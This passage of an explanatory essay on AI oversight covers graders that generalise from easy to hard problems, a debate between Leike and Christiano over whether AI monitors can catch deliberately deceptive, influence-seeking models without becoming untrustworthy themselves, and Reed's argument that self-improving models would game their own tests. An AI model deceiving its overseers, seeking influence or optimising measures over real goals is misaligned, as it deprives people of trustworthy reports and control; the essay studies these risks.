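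A grader may also be able to judge solutions to problems harder than those it was trained on. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained graders on competition problems from the three easier of five difficulty levels, with human supervision of the steps, then used them to score solutions to problems from the two hardest levels. A 7-billion-parameter model trained against such a grader solved 34.0% of MATH500, and a 34-billion-parameter model solved 52.5% when the grader chose among 1,024 attempts at each problem. Far smaller models now do better, but the result was an early sign that people might not have to supervise every level of difficulty.

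Aggarwal and colleagues later made a similar assumption when they trained a judge model on cases with known verdicts and used it to grade others. In both studies, the researchers had correct answers to hard problems, so they could tell whether the grader had helped. For flood defences or legal strategy, nobody would have those answers, and a grader that failed on the hardest cases might look the same as one that worked.

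Leike's argument also covers models that deliberately deceive. If spotting bad behaviour is easier than producing it, a monitor as capable as the model it watches should catch most of it. But Christiano argues that if people can't follow what the models are doing, the monitors must be AI systems too, and the training that produced an influence-seeking model could also produce an influence-seeking monitor. The two disagree mainly about whether people can get a monitor that is as capable as the model but more trustworthy. The experiments so far have tested monitors' capability much more than their trustworthiness.

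### Do models need practice in the real world?

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, doubts that models improving inside a laboratory will become competent at most hard-to-check work. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people target it. Reed argues that nobody gets good at a task without practising it, and that AI companies have no way to let models practise most of the tasks that matter. An isolated system that improved itself would get better at its own tests, and its makers would mistake this for general ability.

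Training data are a large part of the argument. The internet is full of programs, so a model can learn programming from the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet has only descriptions and advice. A model that has read a lot of advice about the board game Dominion learns to write advice that sounds good, which is different from learning to win. Learning more from each example wouldn't help without examples of the right kind. Reed thinks simulations wouldn't help either, because customers and voters reveal what they want only through their choices. Models would therefore have to learn most jobs by doing them for real employers, slowly and in public view.

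If this is right, people will have more time and warning than in the toy model's faster cases. But Reed describes part of the case as a guess and supports much of it with analogies. The experiments on transfer also count somewhat against it, since mathematics training improved some skills that the models hadn't practised. And the essay is about whether models will rapidly become superhuman at everything, whereas the town is at risk once a model is skilled enough to produce plans whose mistakes the council can't see. A model that had learned from advice to sound like an engineer, but hadn't learned engineering, would be a particularly bad choice for the town.

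Practice in the real world would not necessarily fix this. Reed wants voters, customers and company profits to replace benchmarks as the final test, but these are the kinds of measure Christiano expected to diverge from what people want. Real-world feedback also arrives at very different speeds. A model could learn within weeks which flood plans councils approve, but it might have to wait 50 years to learn which ones prevent flooding.
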